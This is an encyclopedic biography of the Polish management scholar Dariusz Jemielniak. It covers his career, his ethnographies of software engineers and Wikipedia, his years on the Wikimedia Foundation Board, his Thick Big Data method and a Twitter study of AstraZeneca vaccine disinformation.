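# Dariusz Jemielniak: management scholar, Wikipedia ethnographer and writer on generative AI

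## Education, academic posts and early research on software engineers

Dariusz Jemielniak (born 1975) is a Polish professor of management at Kozminski University in Warsaw. He made his name with studies of how computer programmers, and later Wikipedia's volunteers, organise their work. He now writes about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request, such as chatbots built on language models. People listen to him on that subject partly because he has been a vice-president of the Polish Academy of Sciences since 2023 and sat for almost ten years on the Board of Trustees of the Wikimedia Foundation, the US nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. He has also co-written books on AI in business and in scholarship. His training is in management and sociology rather than AI engineering, and he approaches technology through the people who work with it.

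### Degrees and university posts

Jemielniak took his master's degree at the University of Warsaw in 2000. He then moved to Kozminski, a private university that grew out of a business school. He finished his doctorate in management there in 2004 under Andrzej Koźmiński, a management scholar with whom he later wrote textbooks. *Menedżerowie w oczach informatyków* ("Managers in the eyes of IT specialists"; Jemielniak, 2007) still used the university's older Polish name, which translates as the Leon Koźmiński School of Entrepreneurship and Management.

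In Poland, scholars who want a senior post normally follow the doctorate with a habilitation, a higher degree based on postdoctoral research. Above that is the title of professor, which the President of the Republic confers for life. According to his biographical page, *Dariusz Jemielniak*, Jemielniak was an assistant professor at Kozminski from 2005, received his habilitation in management and became an associate professor in 2009, and received the presidential title in 2014. He was under forty at the time.

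He later earned a second habilitation, in sociology, which a full professor does not need for promotion. Kozminski University's profile, *Prof. Dariusz Jemielniak*, dates it to 2019, while the Polish Academy of Sciences' profile, *Dariusz Jemielniak*, dates it to 2014. The later date looks right, because his biographical page, which he wrote after receiving the presidential title, mentions only the habilitation in management. At Kozminski he heads the department of Management in Networked and Digital Societies (MINDS).

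Several long research stays abroad, mostly in the United States, punctuate this career:

| Years | University | Host or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Cornell | Fulbright scholar, Department of Anthropology |
| 2007 | Harvard | Visiting scholar |
| 2008 | California, Berkeley | Department of Sociology; software engineers' workplace culture |
| 2011–2012 | Harvard Law School | Lawyers' working lives and Wikipedia's organisational culture |
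| 2015–2016 and 2019–2020 | MIT and Harvard | At MIT, the Center for Collective Intelligence |
| 2019 | Complutense, Madrid | Department of AI |

Apart from these visits, Jemielniak has a lasting tie to Harvard as a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the university. The role connects him to the Center's research community but does not make him a Harvard professor; his chair is in Warsaw. The Center's page *Governance of Technology & the Internet* lists faculty associates separately from directors, fellows, affiliates and staff. Faculty associates may hold professorships elsewhere. The Center describes Ibtissam Bouachrine, for example, as a faculty associate and a professor at Smith College.

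Kozminski University dates Jemielniak's association with the Berkman Klein Center from 2015, while the Academy dates it from 2016. His 2015–2016 stay at Harvard might explain the difference. The center's page on him gives no starting date, but the center called him a faculty associate in an item of June 2026, so the association is current and any account that ends it in 2018 is at best incomplete.

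### Businesses

Jemielniak has run companies alongside his university work. In 2003 he founded ling.pl, which became the largest online dictionary in Poland, and he sold it in 2015. In 2013 he co-founded InstaLing, a free platform for language teachers. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he is still its chief executive and it has more than 200,000 users. He is also vice-chair of the supervisory board of Escola, a listed company that develops mobile apps, according to a Polish Academy of Sciences profile dating from after his Wikimedia trusteeship ended.

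Jemielniak also co-founded RunPixie, a start-up that uses AI to recognise runners in photographs from mass races. As of January 2025 he sat on the board of Campus AI, a company that teaches people to use AI tools, which is a possible conflict of interest when he gives advice on using them.

### Programmers and their managers

Jemielniak began his research by studying software engineers as "knowledge workers", people whose jobs depend mainly on education and intellectual skill. He used the term with some suspicion. In a footnote to *Software engineers or artists?* (Jemielniak, 2008), he remarked that nobody has a clear way to decide whether a plumber must know less than a surgeon. He concluded that "knowledge-intensive" is partly a label that society assigns, much like "professional".

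Jemielniak used ethnography, the long observation of a group, often while taking part in its life. In the software firms, he observed but did not write code. *Managers as lazy, stupid careerists?* (Jemielniak, 2007) draws on fieldwork from 2001 to 2006 in three Polish and two American companies, including interviews with 55 software engineers and five managers. He shadowed some of them through the working day and also asked people to write a short story that opened with a software engineer meeting a manager. He interviewed only salaried staff, leaving out the temporary coders because the permanent staff did not regard them as part of the group. The 2008 article lists 56 engineers and four managers, also in three Polish and two American firms. Since both totals are sixty people, the two articles probably share most of their material.

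Jemielniak used clothing to study the engineers' workplace norms. None of the 55 engineers regularly wore a suit or tie, while every manager and salesperson he met wore both all the time. Most engineers told him that their firm had no dress code, but when he asked what would happen if they turned up in a suit, they said that colleagues would laugh or ask whether they were about to propose to a girlfriend. The engineers thus enforced a dress code among themselves, which they relaxed for meetings with clients, where a suit showed respect.

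The engineers had a lower opinion of managers than of suits. The phrase in the article's title is Jemielniak's summary, not a quotation, but the interviews support much of it. Engineers described managers as people who went into management because they could do nothing else. Their most common complaint was that managers made unrealistic demands because they knew too little about the technology. Jemielniak watched one project manager tell his team about a change that a client wanted and the company had already approved. The programmers protested that they would have to start over. After the manager left, one of them said "It's just software" and the room laughed. The joke came from an earlier project, when somebody had said those words seriously about a late revision. The programmer explained that nobody would ask an engineer to rebuild a bridge, yet managers think a program is as easy to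 change as a written document.

Jemielniak considered whether programmers were fighting for the standing of a profession, as doctors and lawyers once did, but found this explanation a poor fit. Programmers had no fixed course of training and no barrier to entry, they rarely joined professional associations, and most of them did not care. He concluded that their rebellion may instead be part of the job. At one firm he sat in on the welcome talk for two new engineers. The personnel officer, in a suit, joked that nobody took notice of the company's mission statement and that she would be impressed if they read its quality procedures. Management expected programmers to scorn procedure and made allowances for it. Employers could tolerate this scorn while they kept control of the schedule, and four of the five companies tracked programmers' working hours by the clock and through computer logs.

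The 2008 article is also about control. Many of the programmers described their work as art, and several compared a good program to a poem. Jemielniak argued that the word "engineer" suits management better. If programming is engineering, a manager can hand over a specification, treat programmers as interchangeable, and add people to a late project to try to finish sooner. Adding people usually makes the delay worse, as the software engineer Frederick Brooks had argued decades earlier.

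### Time and trust

*Time as symbolic currency in knowledge work* (Jemielniak, 2009) is the most detailed of the early studies. Jemielniak spent four months, four days a week, at a Polish company that he called MicroMachine, which was near Warsaw, had about 200 employees and wrote software mainly for banks. He interviewed 21 software engineers and four managers there between September 2006 and February 2007. When he first arrived, the team was too busy to talk and asked him to return in two weeks. Two weeks later they said the same, and the quiet period never came. The average working week was 63 hours, and a few people reached 80 in a crisis.

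The engineers he shadowed spent up to half their working time discussing problems with colleagues, though he had expected people under such pressure to guard their concentration. He reports that none of them complained about these discussions. But they hated it when a manager came by to ask how the work was going. One compared it to a surgeon having to report to the ward every ten minutes during open-heart surgery. Some engineers came in at 7 a.m. or stayed late to escape these visits. Others unplugged their phones or invented commitments to get out of meetings.

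Jemielniak explains the difference by what time had come to mean in the company. Managers could not tell a good programmer from a bad one by watching them work, and could judge even the finished product only imperfectly. They could see how long people worked, so the company treated hours as a measure of devotion. An engineer who finished on schedule might simply have had too little to do, whereas one who stayed all night had proved his commitment. Jemielniak's best example is an engineer called Peter, whose software may have caused a crash at a bank while he was away sailing. Peter spent a couple of hours on the phone with the office and thought he had contributed very little, but his superiors praised him for giving up part of his holiday. A status check took an engineer's time and left less of it for showing such devotion. A colleague's question was closer to a gift, because it acknowledged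 the engineer's knowledge and the favour would be returned later.

The theory is not the only possible explanation for this pattern. As Jemielniak says himself, colleagues were also the best source of answers to problems that no manual covered, so engineers had a practical reason to welcome them. He also notes that the organisational researcher Leslie Perlow had obtained different results in 1997. His own evidence is not entirely consistent. He writes that nobody found colleagues disruptive, but then that those who received more help than they gave were more willing to call other programmers distracting. The study covers one firm, and he meant it to show how engineers saw their work, not to establish what made projects late.

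The 2009 article includes a story about an analyst who logged in, left his jacket on his chair and drove to the mountains for a long weekend without his manager noticing. Jemielniak took it for a local legend. The 2007 article contains the same story in nearly the same words, but under another company's code name, so the two articles may not be independent.

Distrust made the schedules worse. Engineers knew that finishing early would only bring them another task, so they padded their estimates. A couple admitted that instead of estimating, they tried to guess the date their boss had in mind. Managers suspected the padding and pressed for faster delivery, often without understanding the work. Programmers, however, trusted one another, even across companies. Three times Jemielniak saw someone at MicroMachine ask a friend at a competing firm for help, on the understanding that the favour would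 be returned. He therefore advised employers to let teams of programmers evaluate one another's work, and to use planning software to share information rather than to discipline people.

In *The New Knowledge Workers*, Jemielniak (2012) brought these subjects together in a comparison of Polish and American workplaces, with chapters on bureaucracy, working time, trust and motivation. In the book's account, engineers define themselves against their managers, managers reward visible sacrifice because they cannot easily judge the work, and neither side believes the dates the other gives. On Edward Elgar's page for the book, the Cornell anthropologist Davydd Greenwood concludes that the knowledge society looks more like the factory age of the twentieth century than the utopia that futurists had promised. Greenwood was close to this research, as Jemielniak had thanked him for his help with both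 the 2007 and the 2009 articles. Jemielniak had also thanked Gideon Kunda, who praises the book on the same page, for help with the 2009 article.

Most of the programmers complained about their hours, but many went home and wrote more software for pleasure. One, who spent a few hours a week on this, said that some people write poetry and some like to write programs, and he pointed to open-source software as the place where such efforts combine. Researchers call this open collaboration, in which volunteers join freely and build a shared result. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Jemielniak had begun editing it in 2006, and it became his next research subject.

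## Wikipedia: editor, ethnographer and trustee, 2006–2024

Accounts of when Jemielniak joined Wikipedia range from about 2005 to 2007. Culture.pl's *Dariusz Jemielniak on the Board of the Wikimedia Foundation* credits him with ten years of activity by 2015. The journalist G. Pascal Zachary, who reviewed his book in *Wiki-ki Yay?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), gives the year as 2007. Jemielniak probably did not join to study the site. In *Knowledge or unreality?*, Matetsky (2014) guesses that it began as a hobby and that the idea of combining it with his profession followed fairly soon.

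Jemielniak edits under the name Pundit. Over the years, other volunteers gave him most of the special permissions available on Wikipedia and its sister projects, mainly on the Polish Wikipedia.

| Role | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Administrator | Delete and restore pages, lock them against editing, and block users |
| Bureaucrat | Make an editor an administrator once the community has agreed |
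| Checkuser | See the internet addresses behind registered accounts, mainly to catch one person running several |
| Steward | Grant or withdraw such rights on any Wikimedia project, usually where no local volunteer can act |
| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints that checkusers and others with access to private data broke the privacy rules |

From 2012 he also chaired the Funds Dissemination Committee, a volunteer group that recommends how much money affiliates, such as national chapters, should receive each year. Officially, these posts give their holders no greater say over what an article contains. Much of his book on Wikipedia is about how far practice departs from that principle.

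### *Common Knowledge?*

The book came out in Polish in 2013 with a title meaning "Life of the virtual savages", a play on Bronisław Malinowski's anthropological classic *The Sexual Life of Savages*. Stanford University Press published the English edition, *Common Knowledge? An Ethnography of Wikipedia*, in May 2014. For about six years Jemielniak took part in the work he was studying, which he had not done at the software firms, and he describes himself as a "native anthropologist", a member of the group he studies. He compared the Polish and English Wikipedias, while earlier authors had concentrated on the English one. According to Konieczny (2014), he was also the first Wikipedia administrator to write a book about the site.

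He begins with an argument he had with other editors. It turned personal, and he wrote more heatedly than he would have liked. The Polish Wikipedia's arbitration committee, a panel of editors that rules on disputes, blocked him for a day. He says he now accepts the ruling.

Wikipedia's volunteers like to think of themselves as equals, and Jemielniak argues that this belief causes trouble because it is false. People who edit without an account get the worst treatment. Among registered editors, standing depends on the number of edits, awards and elected posts. Ciesielska (2016), in *On Homo Wikipedius*, notes that the number of edits matters more than their size or importance, so correcting fifty commas in separate edits can raise an editor's standing more than adding one long article in a single edit. The edit count resembles the working hours that managers watched at MicroMachine, the software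 firm in Jemielniak's 2009 article.

Candidates for administrator go through a public discussion in which, by Jemielniak's account, the usual civility rules lapse and the crowd humiliates them. Those who pass keep the post more or less for life. He thinks these facts are connected, because the discussion is the last time ordinary editors have any power over the person they are promoting. Wikipedians have an old saying that adminship is "no big deal". Jemielniak, who had been through a procedure for recalling administrators, says this is true only until somebody threatens to take the post away. He finds the idea of a secret cabal of administrators laughable, but grants that administrators talk in private and act, half knowingly, as a group.

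He blames the gap between promised equality and actual rank for much of Wikipedia's difficulty in keeping editors and finding new administrators. This is the least secure part of the argument, because years of observation can show that editors resent rank, but finding out how many left because of it would require asking former editors.

### Gdańsk or Danzig

The book's longest worked example is a dispute on the English Wikipedia over whether to call a Baltic port Gdańsk or Danzig. The city is now Polish and is called Gdańsk, but for centuries most of its inhabitants spoke German and called it Danzig, even during the more than three hundred years when it belonged to the Polish crown. Historians writing in English have used both names, so each side could cite respectable sources.

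The dispute began in 2003. Editors changed the name back and forth in many articles and argued at length on the discussion pages. Wikipedia's policies did not settle the matter, because both names were correct and the question was when to use which. The discussions were supposed to end in consensus but did not.

Early in 2005 the editors held a vote, which was awkward because under a Wikipedia rule the site is not a democracy and polls cannot replace discussion. They divided the city's history into periods and voted on a name for each. The result was Gdańsk before 1308, Danzig from 1308 to 1945, and Gdańsk again afterwards. Biographies of clearly German people would use Danzig, those of clearly Polish people would use Gdańsk, and the first mention in an article would also give the other name.

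The voters also made the result enforceable. Wikipedia normally forbids an editor to undo other people's changes to a page more than three times in a day. The vote exempted anyone restoring the agreed name, so defenders of the result could continue indefinitely while opponents had to stop after three attempts. This made it pointless to go on fighting, even for editors who still disagreed with the result.

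Jemielniak uses the episode to sort conflicts by whether the parties are confrontational and whether they are equally committed to the rules. In what he calls the domination model, the most stubborn editor wins by outlasting everyone else, and may not have the best sources or arguments. In the stalemate model, nobody wins, and the editors wear themselves out repeating the same quarrel. He does not deny that editors also reach agreement through friendly discussion, but he thinks conflict is at least as common as collaboration and calls Wikipedia a "community of dissensus".

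He adds that an established consensus is almost impossible to change, regardless of the official policy on reopening it. Veteran editors who have already argued a question exhaustively do not want to discuss it again, and they block any attempt to revive it. Newcomers therefore have little chance of changing earlier decisions.

The Gdańsk dispute cannot show how often stubbornness wins, because it is a single, extreme case from Wikipedia's early years, reputedly the longest content dispute in the site's history. Matetsky, who sat on the English Wikipedia's arbitration committee, praised Jemielniak's account of the arguments and of why they ended as they did, but wanted some discussion of whether the Wikipedia of 2014 would handle the same question in the same way. He also remarked that nobody knew whether most edit wars end in agreement or with one side leaving. *Making the Sausage*, a post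 on the blog The Wikipedian, calls the typology useful but hard to recognise in practice, where a single topic may produce 50,000 words of argument.

### Trust in procedures

Wikipedia's editors quarrel a lot, mostly under pseudonyms, but still work together. Jemielniak argues that this is because they trust the procedures more than they trust one another. Every edit stays on record under a username or an internet address, and anyone can look it up years later. He compares the result to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, except that on Wikipedia everybody watches everybody else. Experienced editors learn to write as if someone might quote any sentence against them. Because the system catches most troublemakers, editors can assume that a stranger means well.

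His main example is the Essjay affair. An active editor had embellished his biography to look more knowledgeable about religion, and *The New Yorker* quoted him in an article about Wikipedia. After the editor was exposed, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales tried to curb such misrepresentation, but many editors wanted to stay anonymous, and Wales gave way. Jemielniak thinks an open project needs this indifference to credentials, because most volunteers have none and would leave if a professor's word counted for more. But he acknowledges that few scholars stay, because they get little credit for contributing when articles are unsigned and anyone can rewrite an expert's work.

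Jemielniak thinks Wales could have become the site's dictator but lost the chance, partly by choice and partly by using his power clumsily at the wrong moments. Leadership then spread among the volunteers. In the book, Jemielniak also rejects Wikipedia's claim that it is "not a bureaucracy", though he thinks the word describes only part of how it is organised. He calls it a "heterarchy", meaning a loose organisation that rewards merit and has no single centre of power. The Wikimedia Foundation and the national chapters have paid staff and formal structures, and he describes lasting failures of communication between the Foundation and the volunteers.

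### Reviews of the book

Konieczny called the book an excellent analysis and a valuable addition to a small library. He and Matetsky both wrote for *The Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce. They are long-standing editors, so they could tell whether Jemielniak had his facts right. Matetsky found the incidents accurately described but often ten years old. He thought the book lacked a unifying theme and wanted more on what past disputes could teach. Jemielniak had told an online forum that he would be surprised to sell more than 500 copies. Matetsky thought the book deserved better, though he expected its academic style and price to put people off.

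Both reviewers also found places where readers have only Jemielniak's word. Matetsky observed that Jemielniak says he accepts his one-day block, yet tells the story so that the ruling sounds terribly unfair, and that people who cannot read Polish will never hear the other side. Konieczny pointed to a passage describing how Jemielniak influenced the Polish Wikipedia's style rules by arranging for an expert to issue an opinion on a point of language, which editors then cited as a reliable source. Jemielniak usually links to the pages he discusses, but he gave no source for this episode, in which he was a principal actor.

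Zachary, who reviewed the book from outside the community, was harsher. He admired Jemielniak's command of the procedures but thought him too close to his fellow editors and too fond of tedious internal debates. He also said that Jemielniak neglects race, and treats the editors' lack of diversity (more than 90% were men) as a social problem without asking how it affects the articles. His most serious charge is that Jemielniak confuses collecting knowledge with creating it. Wikipedia forbids original research, so its success cannot show that volunteers without a hierarchy could do the work of scholars. That objection is sound, but it applies to the book's closing speculation about a revolution in the production of knowledge, not to its account of how editors behave.

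Jemielniak was also close to his subject in a way these reviewers did not emphasize. While he was finishing the book, he chaired the committee that recommended grants to the Wikimedia chapters, and the book's last chapter is about relations between those organizations and the Foundation. The position gave him knowledge that few researchers could get, but also a stake in those relations.

### Positions and the 2015 election

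In a 2014 article for *Slate*, "The Unbearable Bureaucracy of Wikipedia", Jemielniak argued that the site had become too legalistic to attract and keep the new editors it needed, and he suggested concrete reforms. Matetsky recommended the article to Wikipedians more warmly than the book. In 2015 Jemielniak stood for the Wikimedia Foundation's Board of Trustees. His programme included less red tape, according to Science in Poland's *Dariusz Jemielniak the Wikipedia board of trustees*. He told Culture.pl that he also wanted to involve more academics and make the organisation less English-centred.

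The Signpost asked the candidates to rank ten priorities. Tony1 and Resident Mario (2015), in *Three new community-elected trustees announced, incumbents out*, reported that Jemielniak ranked better software for readers first, better software for editors second, keeping editors sixth and participation from the global south seventh. A low rank does not mean opposition, and he may have expected better software to help newcomers; he ranked VisualEditor, which lets people edit without learning Wikipedia's markup, fourth. Still, a reader of the *Slate* article would have expected him to rank keeping editors higher.

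Companies and public figures hire people to write about them on Wikipedia, and many volunteers regard this as corruption. Jemielniak strongly opposed a complete ban on paid editing and favoured allowing it under conditions. James Heilman, a Canadian emergency physician who won a seat in the same election, took a neutral position.

Jemielniak ranked the shortage of women among editors fifth, close to the average for the other candidates, but the election led him to speak about women's representation. Voters could support a candidate, oppose one or stay neutral, and the organisers ranked candidates by their supporting votes as a share of supporting and opposing votes combined. Of 5,167 voters, 2,028 supported Jemielniak, the second-highest number, and he finished first under this formula. María Sefidari had the most supporters, 2,184, and Phoebe Ayers had the third most, but opposing votes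 put them fourth and fifth, and both women lost their seats on the Board. The three winners were Jemielniak, Heilman and Denny Vrandečić, the founder of the database Wikidata.

Jemielniak wrote after the election that "gender diversity took a major hit." He called opposing votes highly controversial, partly because people in some cultures are more willing to cast them than people in others. He would have won a seat himself on supporting votes alone.

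Jemielniak stayed interested in bringing academics to Wikipedia throughout his years as a trustee. At the 2024 Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, he joined a panel on how universities could open up and where wiki projects fit into open science.

### On the Board, 2015–2024

The Board of Trustees governs the Foundation, which runs the servers, employs the staff and distributes the money. The Board does not decide what articles contain. According to The Signpost (2015), it had up to ten members in 2015: Wales in a founder's seat, two people chosen by chapters and similar groups, three chosen by a vote of the volunteers, and four experts chosen by the other trustees. The winners of the volunteers' vote join the Board only once the trustees appoint them. Under the bylaws, a majority of trustees can remove any colleague at any time without giving a reason.

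Jemielniak joined the Board in July 2015. His university's press office wrongly announced that he was the first trustee from outside the United States and Western Europe. The Argentine Patricio Lorente was already a trustee and became the Board's chair later that year.

At the end of December 2015 the trustees voted eight to two to remove Heilman, who had been in office for about six months. The Wikipedian's *The Crisis at New Montgomery Street* reported that Jemielniak and Heilman himself voted against the resolution, so Vrandečić, the third trustee whom the volunteers had chosen, voted for it. The Signpost's *WMF Board dismisses community-elected trustee* (2015) quoted a complaint by Pete Forsyth, who had briefly been a candidate that year, that eight trustees with little accountability had overruled several hundred volunteers and the trustee with the most supporting votes in the organisation's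 history. He must have meant Jemielniak, because Heilman had received fewer votes, 1,857.

The Board gave no reasons at first. It later published answers to questions, stating that the other trustees lacked confidence in Heilman's discretion, judgement and ability to keep Board information confidential. In The Signpost's *The WMF's age of discontent* (2016), Heilman dismissed this as an attempt to discredit him and distract people from the real issues. His *Transparency* (2016) described a "culture of secrecy" that he had tried to change. He accepted that some matters must stay private, but thought the Foundation's overall strategy should not be one of them.

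The two accounts are more similar than they seem, since both concern how much a trustee may tell the people who voted for him. Outsiders could not judge who was right without knowing what Heilman had disclosed or wanted to disclose. Jemielniak voted against the removal, but he could have done so without accepting all of Heilman's account.

More anger followed in January 2016, when the Board collectively decided to appoint Arnnon Geshuri. Many editors opposed him because of his part in an antitrust case about the hiring of technology workers. A motion of no confidence gathered 70 supporters in just over a day, according to The Signpost's *Vote of no confidence; WMF trustees speak out* (2016), and Geshuri stepped down that month.

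In May 2017 the volunteers elected Sefidari, Jemielniak and Heilman from nine candidates, each with roughly 80% support, according to The Signpost's *Global elections* (2017). That figure is not comparable with the 39% of voters who backed Jemielniak in 2015 if the organisers again left neutral votes out of the calculation. In August the Wikimedia Foundation (2017) confirmed all three for three-year terms, returning Heilman to the Board that had removed him.

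By 2019 Jemielniak was chairing the Human Resources Committee and sitting on the Board Governance Committee, according to a list of appointments that Sefidari, by then the Board's chair, sent to the movement's mailing list. He was also one of two trustees who liaised with the Funds Dissemination Committee, which he had once led.

His second term was due to end in 2020, but the Board postponed the next election because of the pandemic. The election took place in August 2021 and filled four seats for three-year terms (Wikimedia Foundation, 2021). To vote, most people needed at least 300 edits in total and 20 in the preceding six months. Voters now ranked the candidates, and when a candidate was eliminated, their votes passed to each voter's next choice. Smallbones (2021), in *Board of Trustees candidates*, expected this method to favour people with broad support over those with an intense following.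 Ranking also removed the opposing votes that Jemielniak had criticised six years earlier. He won one of the four seats, and the Board reappointed him.

During this last term, the Board refused to ratify the Movement Charter, a document on how the movement should govern itself, which volunteers had spent several years preparing. This was also a collective decision, though one volunteer quoted in Bri, HaeB and colleagues (2024), in *One election's end, another election's beginning*, associated it mainly with two other trustees, Victoria Doronina and Lorenzo Losa. Both won re-election that autumn. Jemielniak was not among the twelve candidates.

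Jemielniak left the Wikimedia Foundation's Board in December 2024 after nearly nine and a half years as a trustee, though some biographies wrongly extend his service into 2025. On 19 December 2024 Nataliia Tymkiv announced on Meta-Wiki's *Wikimedia Foundation Board noticeboard* that the Board had appointed the four winners of the 2024 election, and she thanked Jemielniak and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight as its two departing members.

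## Large-scale data, disinformation and the Polish Academy of Sciences

Jemielniak's book on Wikipedia drew on years of taking part in its community and observing it. While he was a trustee, he began combining this kind of research with statistical analysis of large online datasets, an approach he named Thick Big Data. He has used it to study vaccine disinformation, among other topics.

### Why he turned to numbers

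In *Socjologia 2.0*, Jemielniak (2018) warned Polish sociologists that they were losing their subject to competitors. Much of social life had moved online, where companies such as Facebook, Google and Visa recorded it in more detail than any survey could. These companies rarely shared their data. Physicists and computer scientists had begun to answer sociological questions with whatever data they could get, without worrying about sociology's debates over method. Jemielniak thought sociologists would have to learn data analysis or become irrelevant. He also proposed reversing the usual burden of proof, so that sociologists who leave the internet out of a project have to explain why.

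He also had a scientific reason, which was that records of behaviour can correct what people say about themselves. Surveys of racial stereotypes had long relied on people's stated preferences, and sociologists learned how much asking had distorted the answers only when they looked at data from dating sites. People's diaries of where they had been could also differ widely from GPS records.

Jemielniak did not expect sociologists to beat data scientists at statistics. Their advantage was a long tradition of fieldwork, which could supply the motives and context that the numbers lacked. He acknowledged that this was partly a strategy for keeping sociology alive. Whether studies that combine fieldwork with large-scale data produce better findings depends on how well the two parts fit together.

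In a Polish book on the sociology of the internet, Jemielniak (2019) says that he added large-scale data research to his qualitative and theoretical work, which he continued. Oxford University Press published an extended English version, *Thick Big Data*, in 2020. His second habilitation, in sociology, probably dates from 2019.

### The procedure

The word "thick" comes from "thick description", which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous as a name for accounts that explain what an action means to the people involved. Jemielniak takes the phrase "thick data" from an earlier writer, Tricia Wang. In the 2019 book he sets out the stages of a project roughly as follows:

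1. Collect a large quantitative dataset, such as posts on a social network or answers to an online survey.
2. Search it for regularities. The tools include ordinary statistics, machine learning, network analysis (mapping who is connected to whom) and culturomics (tracking how often words occur in very large bodies of text).
3. Pick out what most needs explaining, especially results that are surprising.
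4. Study those cases closely through digital ethnography, interviews, case studies or analysis of the stories and memes that people share.
5. Use the close study to interpret the numbers.

A researcher can also go the other way, starting with fieldwork, forming a theory and then testing it on a large dataset.

Jemielniak's best example of what the quantitative pass can find is a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, which used the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 people who had taken a free psychological test. From the likes alone, their model identified men's sexual orientation with 88% accuracy and distinguished African Americans from white Americans with 95% accuracy. Some of the clues were obvious, but an ethnographer could spend years with Facebook users and never notice others. Liking *The Colbert Report*, a satirical television programme, went with high intelligence,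 and liking Harley-Davidson with low intelligence.

But the model doesn't show why the pattern exists, and a search through enough variables will also turn up correlations that are due to chance. *Researching Social Networks* cites the failure of Google Flu, which tried to track influenza from internet searches. To learn the reasons behind a pattern, researchers can use what Jemielniak calls an interview about traces, in which they show people the data they have left behind and ask them to comment on it. He also describes a project by Tobias Bornakke and Brian Due, who combined the GPS tracks of 371 cyclists with interviews and observation.

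Fieldwork also has blind spots, because a researcher who observes a forum sees accounts rather than the people behind them. One person may run several accounts and even stage an argument between them. Several people may share one account, and some accounts are bots, programs that post automatically. Statistical tools can help detect such cases. But a program that collects public posts will miss much of what a patient observer would see. In his early research on Polish opponents of vaccination, Jemielniak found that they talked differently in open Facebook groups, closed groups, internet forums and private wikis.

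The third stage is the weakest part of the scheme. Which cases seem surprising depends on what the researcher expected, so two teams with the same dataset could choose different cases and reach different interpretations. Jemielniak admits that different kinds of data will not always fit together easily and asks for a "sensible" interpretation that draws on both, but he gives no rule for deciding which should prevail when they conflict. The reverse order offers some protection, because researchers can then test a theory from fieldwork on other data and may find that it fails.

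The basic idea was not new either. Jemielniak cites researchers who in 1999 recommended mixing quantitative and qualitative methods in online research, although the publisher describes *Thick Big Data* (Jemielniak, 2020) as the first book to combine the two kinds of data systematically. The book's contribution is more practical. In a review for *Information Research*, Olson (2020) praised its advice on data sources and software, which beginners usually take a long time to find for themselves, and its account of how digital ethnography differs from traditional ethnography. She was less sure who the book was for, and could not always see why some topics got more detail than others.

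Olson disagreed with Jemielniak mainly about storing data. Jemielniak recommended using Chromebooks and Google's cloud to keep research data secure, and thought researchers' reluctance to use the cloud was unjustified. Olson did not want to hand sensitive material to a few powerful American companies. Her objection is awkward for Jemielniak, who had complained two years earlier about how much social data such companies control. He was thinking of theft and loss, and a large provider may well protect against those better than a university laptop, but Olson's concern was the provider itself.

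### Tweets about the AstraZeneca vaccine

In 2021, Jemielniak and Yaroslav Krempovych used the method to study how Twitter users discussed AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. They collected 221,922 tweets posted with the hashtag #AstraZeneca between 1 January and 22 March that year, and analysed the 50,080 in English. They split the period at 7 March, when Austria suspended a batch of the vaccine after one person died and another fell ill.

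First they counted links to news sites in tweets with more than ten retweets. Before 7 March, four of the ten leading sites were established Western media: AFP, Politico, the *Telegraph* and the *Guardian*. All four dropped out of the top ten afterwards. GreatGameIndia, a site known for conspiracy theories, rose from fifth place to second. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led in both periods.

They then looked for coordination. A program compared the texts of tweets and scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. They set the threshold for a match at 0.8 and linked the accounts that had posted matching texts. They also ran the accounts through Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, and counted those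 with a probability of at least 0.76 as bots.

The largest network had 111 accounts, of which 74 passed the bot threshold. The researchers read its tweets and found praise for Bangladeshi prime minister Sheikh Hasina's handling of the pandemic, and messages about India's vaccine donations to Bangladesh. They classed this as astroturfing, a centrally organised campaign that poses as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people.

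The second-largest network had 37 accounts, 13 of which passed the same threshold. But the accounts belonged mostly to staff and senior officials of the European Commission, who were sharing a commissioner's remarks in support of vaccines. The links had come through software that helps employees share their organisation's messages. An analyst who hadn't read the profiles and tweets would have found two groups of accounts posting near-identical text, many of them apparently bots, and could easily have called both groups disinformation. This is the study's best argument for combining the methods. It also casts some doubt on the bot counts, because Botometer may have mistaken officials who used a sharing tool for bots.

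The study's broader conclusions are less secure. Jemielniak and Krempovych wrote that discussion of the vaccine on Twitter was full of disinformation, but they did not check a sample of the claims. Instead, they relied largely on the sites' reputations and on whether the coverage was negative. Some of the negative news was true. In April 2021, the European Union's medicines regulator concluded that unusual blood clots were a very rare side effect of the vaccine.

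The ranking of sites also depends on the retweet cut-off. Among tweets with more than two retweets, the Saudi-owned channel Al Arabiya came first in both periods, while RT rose from third to second. None of the 100 most retweeted tweets linked to RT, but it did well among tweets with a moderate number of retweets. The authors thought this might point to an organised group spreading its stories, but a broadcaster that publishes many stories for a large and loyal audience could also produce this pattern. Similarly, tweets praising a government do not prove who paid for them.

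The authors acknowledged that they had covered a short period and a single hashtag. They also left out most of the tweets they had collected because fewer than a quarter were in English. Their design could not show whether the tweets changed anyone's mind about being vaccinated.

Jemielniak has also done quantitative work on subjects other than disinformation. A 2021 article he wrote with two co-authors used 199 million Reddit posts to test Godwin's law, an old joke that any online discussion will end in a comparison with the Nazis if it goes on long enough. The Academy's profile of him lists the article among his key publications.

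Four grants have supported his research on people who dispute scientific knowledge. Kozminski University gives these subjects and dates:

| Year | Programme | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Uwertura | Alternative methods of creating knowledge |
| 2020 | Opus | Denial of climate change on the internet |
| 2021 | Maestro | Detecting disinformation bots |
| 2021 | Gospostrateg | Building trust in vaccines |

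The National Science Centre, which funds basic research in Poland, runs the first three programmes. Gospostrateg funds applied research meant to inform public policy.

### *Collaborative Society*

In the same year as *Thick Big Data*, Jemielniak published a more hopeful book, *Collaborative Society*, with Aleksandra Przegalińska, a Kozminski researcher with whom he later wrote about AI. The weekly *Polityka* named it one of the year's twenty most important books for understanding the world.

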